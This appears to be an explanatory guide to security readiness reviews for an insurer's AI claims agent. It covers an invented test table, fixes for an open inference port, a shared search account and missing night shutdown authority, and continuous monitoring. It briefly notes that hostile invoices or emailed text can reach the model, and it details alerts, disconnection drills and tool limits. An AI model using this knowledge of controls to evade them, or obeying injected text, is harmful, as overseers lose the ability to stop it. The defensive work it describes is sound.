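Suppose the insurer's engineers have built the cluster and a small team has three weeks to check it. (The results are invented.)

| Claim | Evidence | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person is accountable for the system's security | Signed job description; interview | Confirmed | Pass |
| The threat model covers all 12 services | Developer's threat model and the insurer's additions, compared with the list of services | Confirmed | Pass |
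| Only 14 connections work inside the cluster | Test of all 132 | 14 worked, 118 failed | Pass |
| The inference server answers only the scaffolding | Request without a credential from the office network | Server returned its list of models | **Stop** |
| Handlers can search only files they may read | Index settings; search for a marked legal document | One shared account reads all 400,000 documents; the handler got the legal one | **Stop** |
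| The claims tool refuses payments above the estimate | Direct call to the tool with a higher amount | Refused | Pass |
| The server loads only signed model files | Attempt to load a copy with one byte changed | Refused | Pass |
| An unexpected outgoing connection alerts someone | Attempt from the inference server at 23:00 | Duty engineer responded in six minutes | Pass |
| Someone can disconnect the system at night | Roles list; interview; drill at 02:10 | Only the head of IT may, and did not answer until 07:25 | **Stop** |
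| People who change departments lose their old access promptly | Test account moved to another group | Old access lasted 19 hours | Accept until 31 March 2027 |

The accountable person refuses the launch because of the three stop findings.

An engineer had opened a second port on the inference server so that data scientists could compare two versions of the model, and requests to that port bypassed the proxy. The script that tried all 132 connections missed this because it ran only between services inside the cluster. A tester found it by plugging a laptop into a network socket in a meeting room.

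The engineers close the port, remove it from the files that build the server, and give the data scientists a separate test machine with no customer data. The tester then repeats the request from the same socket, tries the server's other ports, and sends a request from the document importer, which has a valid identity but no permission to use the model. All of these attempts fail. A handler's ordinary question still works, which shows that they didn't fail because the server had crashed. Finally, the engineers rebuild the server from its files, and the tester gets the same results.

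The design called for each search to run with the handler's own access rights. In an interview, an engineer explains that the team used one shared account instead to meet a deadline and planned to replace it after launch.

The engineers switch to tokens that identify the handler, turn on the filter and delete the shared account. For the retest, the team puts a document containing a nonsense phrase in each restricted folder. A search from a lawyer's test account finds the document in the legal folder, but a search from a handler's test account does not. The tester also queries the index directly with the handler's token, because the model may have received a document without mentioning it in its answer. A search with the old shared account's password also fails.

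Sampling would provide weak evidence here because even a small error rate could expose thousands of documents. If the tester tried 300 random documents that the handler is not allowed to read and the index returned none, the tester could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent, were wrongly open. But the handler is allowed to read only 6,000 of the 400,000 documents, and 1 per cent of the other 394,000 is 3,940. NIST (2016) describes automated assessments as comparing a desired state with the actual one, and the insurer can do that for every document. A program compares each document's list of permitted readers on the file server with the copy of that list in the index, and the team corrects any mismatches and repeats the comparison.

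The night duty engineer recognised the simulated theft and knew how to isolate the server, but did not have permission to do so. With outgoing traffic limited to 10 megabits per second, a real thief could have copied about 24 gigabytes before the head of IT answered.

To fix this, the insurer signs a standing authorization for the on-call engineer to isolate components, and sets up a new rota that keeps the head of claims or a deputy on call to decide on a complete shutdown. If neither answers within 15 minutes, the engineer may shut everything down. The team repeats the drill on another night, with a different engineer and with the head of claims deliberately unreachable. The engineer isolates the server in nine minutes, by which time a thief would have taken about 0.7 gigabytes. The deputy orders the full shutdown, and the team confirms that open sessions, a running agent and the nightly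 import all stop.

The importer copies reader lists once a night, so somebody who moves from one claims team to another can search the old team's files for up to a day. The insurer could copy the lists every few minutes, but only after upgrading the file server. The harm is limited because the index contains no legal or personnel files until the upgrade, the log records each search, and people who leave the company lose their login at once. The head of claims accepts the risk until 31 March 2027, when the upgrade is due. If the upgrade is late, the insurer will remove the affected folders from the index unless the head of claims signs again.

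The outside testers then spend two weeks on the system and find nothing that meets a stop condition. The accountable person approves the system for motor claims only, for six months, with a handler confirming every change to a claim. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to take autonomy away, so approval for all claims should depend on the results from these six months.

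### Changes that reopen the review

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model or version | Accuracy, performance and security tests, including hostile invoices; signature on the file |
| New tool | Threat model, permissions, fixed limits and shutdown |
| New data source | Who can write to it, who may read it, and whether the filter applies |
| New accountable person | All accepted risks, with a new signature |
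| Break-in or near-miss | The controls that failed and the alerts that should have caught it |

NSA and its partners ask for a full evaluation before an organisation redeploys an updated model. For changes in general, NIST's approach is to reassess only the controls that the change affects and to reuse earlier results where possible. Both approaches make sense for the insurer. A new model may respond differently to any input, so the team reruns every test of the model's behaviour but does not need to repeat the night drill.

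New data sources are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If the insurer connects the mailbox where garages send complaints, anyone can send text to the model by email. The person who connects the mailbox may see only a new folder on a settings page, so the insurer should require the same approval for new connections as it does for enabling an agent.

### A model behind a supplier's interface

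If the insurer uses a provider's model instead, it cannot inspect the inference server or try to load an altered file. NIST's framework covers this case with an "authorization to use". The customer reads the evidence from the provider's own approval, asks for more if there are gaps, adds its own controls where the provider will not, and explicitly accepts the remaining risk. NIST acknowledges that a customer of a mass-market service can see little of how the provider runs it and usually cannot require specific controls.

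| Claim | Evidence available to the customer |
|---|---|
| The supplier's servers refuse strangers | Independent audit report; summary of a penetration test |
| The supplier does not train on the insurer's questions | Contract, perhaps supported by an audit |
| The supplier deletes questions after 30 days | Contract and audit report |
| The model has not changed | Notice clause; a fixed set of test questions, run daily |
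| Handlers can search only permitted files | The insurer's own test, if it runs the index |
| Someone can disconnect the system at night | The insurer's own drill, which withdraws its access key |

An audit report is useful only if it covers the service the insurer is buying, which may be newer than the report. The insurer should also check the report for exceptions the auditor found and tasks the supplier leaves to customers. It needs the supplier's permission before its penetration testers attack the supplier's systems. A contract gives the insurer a remedy if it discovers that the supplier kept the questions, but does not stop the supplier from keeping them. The insurer should not send data that would cause intolerable harm if the supplier broke its promise.

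FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets rules for how cloud suppliers to the US government give notice of changes. Existing suppliers must start following them in January 2027, subject to a grace period. Routine patches are exempt. Suppliers must announce a "transformative" change, such as a new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way from existing services, at least 30 business days before starting it. But adding a model to an approved AI service, without exposing the data to new services, is only an "adaptive" change, which the supplier must report within ten business days after finishing.

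If the insurer's contract had a similar clause and the supplier also made the new model the default, handlers could be using it for two weeks before anyone at the insurer knew. The insurer should ask for a fixed model version and run its own tests before switching.

### A firm without a security team

An insurance broker with 12 staff cannot spend three weeks on a review or hire penetration testers for every change. It can still apply the same stop conditions if it keeps the system simple. Suppose it wants a finished chat product that reads its shared files. The owner makes one person responsible, and that person spends an afternoon on these checks:

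1. List everything the product can read and do, and turn off whatever the firm does not need.
2. Log in from an unfamiliar computer and confirm that the product demands a second factor.
3. From a junior employee's account, ask for the payroll file.
4. Disconnect the product from the files, confirm that it can no longer answer from them, and write down the steps for a colleague.
5. Read the supplier's terms on training, deletion and reporting of breaches, and keep a dated copy.

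A colleague who did not set up the product should do the second and third checks. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) allows self-assessment, and using a different colleague makes it slightly more independent. If the junior employee can open the payroll file, the firm has to correct the folder's permissions before connecting the product. If nobody can work out what a connection allows, the firm should leave it off. The firm should not let the product make payments or send email on its own, because it has nobody to watch the alerts. If it needs those functions, it should pay one outside IT company to set them up and another to test them.

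### Do reviews become paperwork?

NIST said in its 2021 announcement that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". Many organisations still use them that way because filling in a form is cheaper than running a test and much less likely to delay a launch.

The British government's experience supports the objection, at least for self-assessments. The government relied on departments to assess themselves until April 2023, when it introduced GovAssure, a scheme with independent reviewers. Computer Weekly quotes an official who told MPs that the government was "probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment". *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, from Britain's National Audit Office, reports that the reviewers found significant gaps. In GovAssure's first year, 35 departments assessed 72 of their critical systems and independent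 reviewers checked 58, according to a digest of the British audit published by NIK, Poland's national audit office.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* lists asset management, monitoring and response planning among the weak areas. The insurer's night-duty problem is one of response planning. Response plans are easy to approve on paper, which may be why so many turn out to be poor.

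Independent reviews can therefore find problems, but somebody still has to fix them. In September 2026, Poireault reported in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* that the government was moving away from mandatory controls after a critical audit exposed failures in its 2022 cyber strategy. The GovAssure results also count gaps rather than break-ins, so they cannot show whether reviewed systems suffer fewer attacks.

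The best way to keep the readiness check from becoming a paperwork exercise is to write each claim so that a test can prove it false, and to stop the launch if a test fails. For example, "A handler's account cannot open this legal file" can be tested in ten seconds, while "Access is appropriately restricted" is too vague to test. The insurer should also count the findings it has fixed and retested, because the number of completed forms is not evidence of security.

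### Does a one-time review age too quickly?

A review describes the system on the day of the tests. If an engineer reopens the inference server's port at a random point in the year, an annual review will detect the change after six months on average, compared with 12 hours for a script that repeats the test every night.

NIST's framework allows "ongoing authorization", in which the responsible official relies on continuous monitoring instead of a fixed expiry date. The organisation must first complete a full review from scratch and have a working monitoring programme. The review is needed because a nightly comparison misses problems already present in the state it compares against. If the insurer had started monitoring before its review, the script would have treated the shared account as normal.

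FedRAMP is adopting a similar approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that cloud suppliers must now submit quarterly reports listing accepted vulnerabilities, transformative changes and reported incidents. The earlier rules effectively required only periodic vulnerability scans. The insurer can ask its suppliers for the same information, even though it is not a federal agency. It is too early to know whether quarterly reporting leads to fewer breaches.

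NIST expects people to assess the controls that automation cannot cover by hand at set intervals. The insurer could add its connections and reader lists to the nightly comparison of server settings, run a night drill each quarter, and bring back outside testers once a year or after a major change. The monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing, since a script that has stopped running sends no alerts. Once a month, somebody should open a harmless test port and check that the alert arrives.
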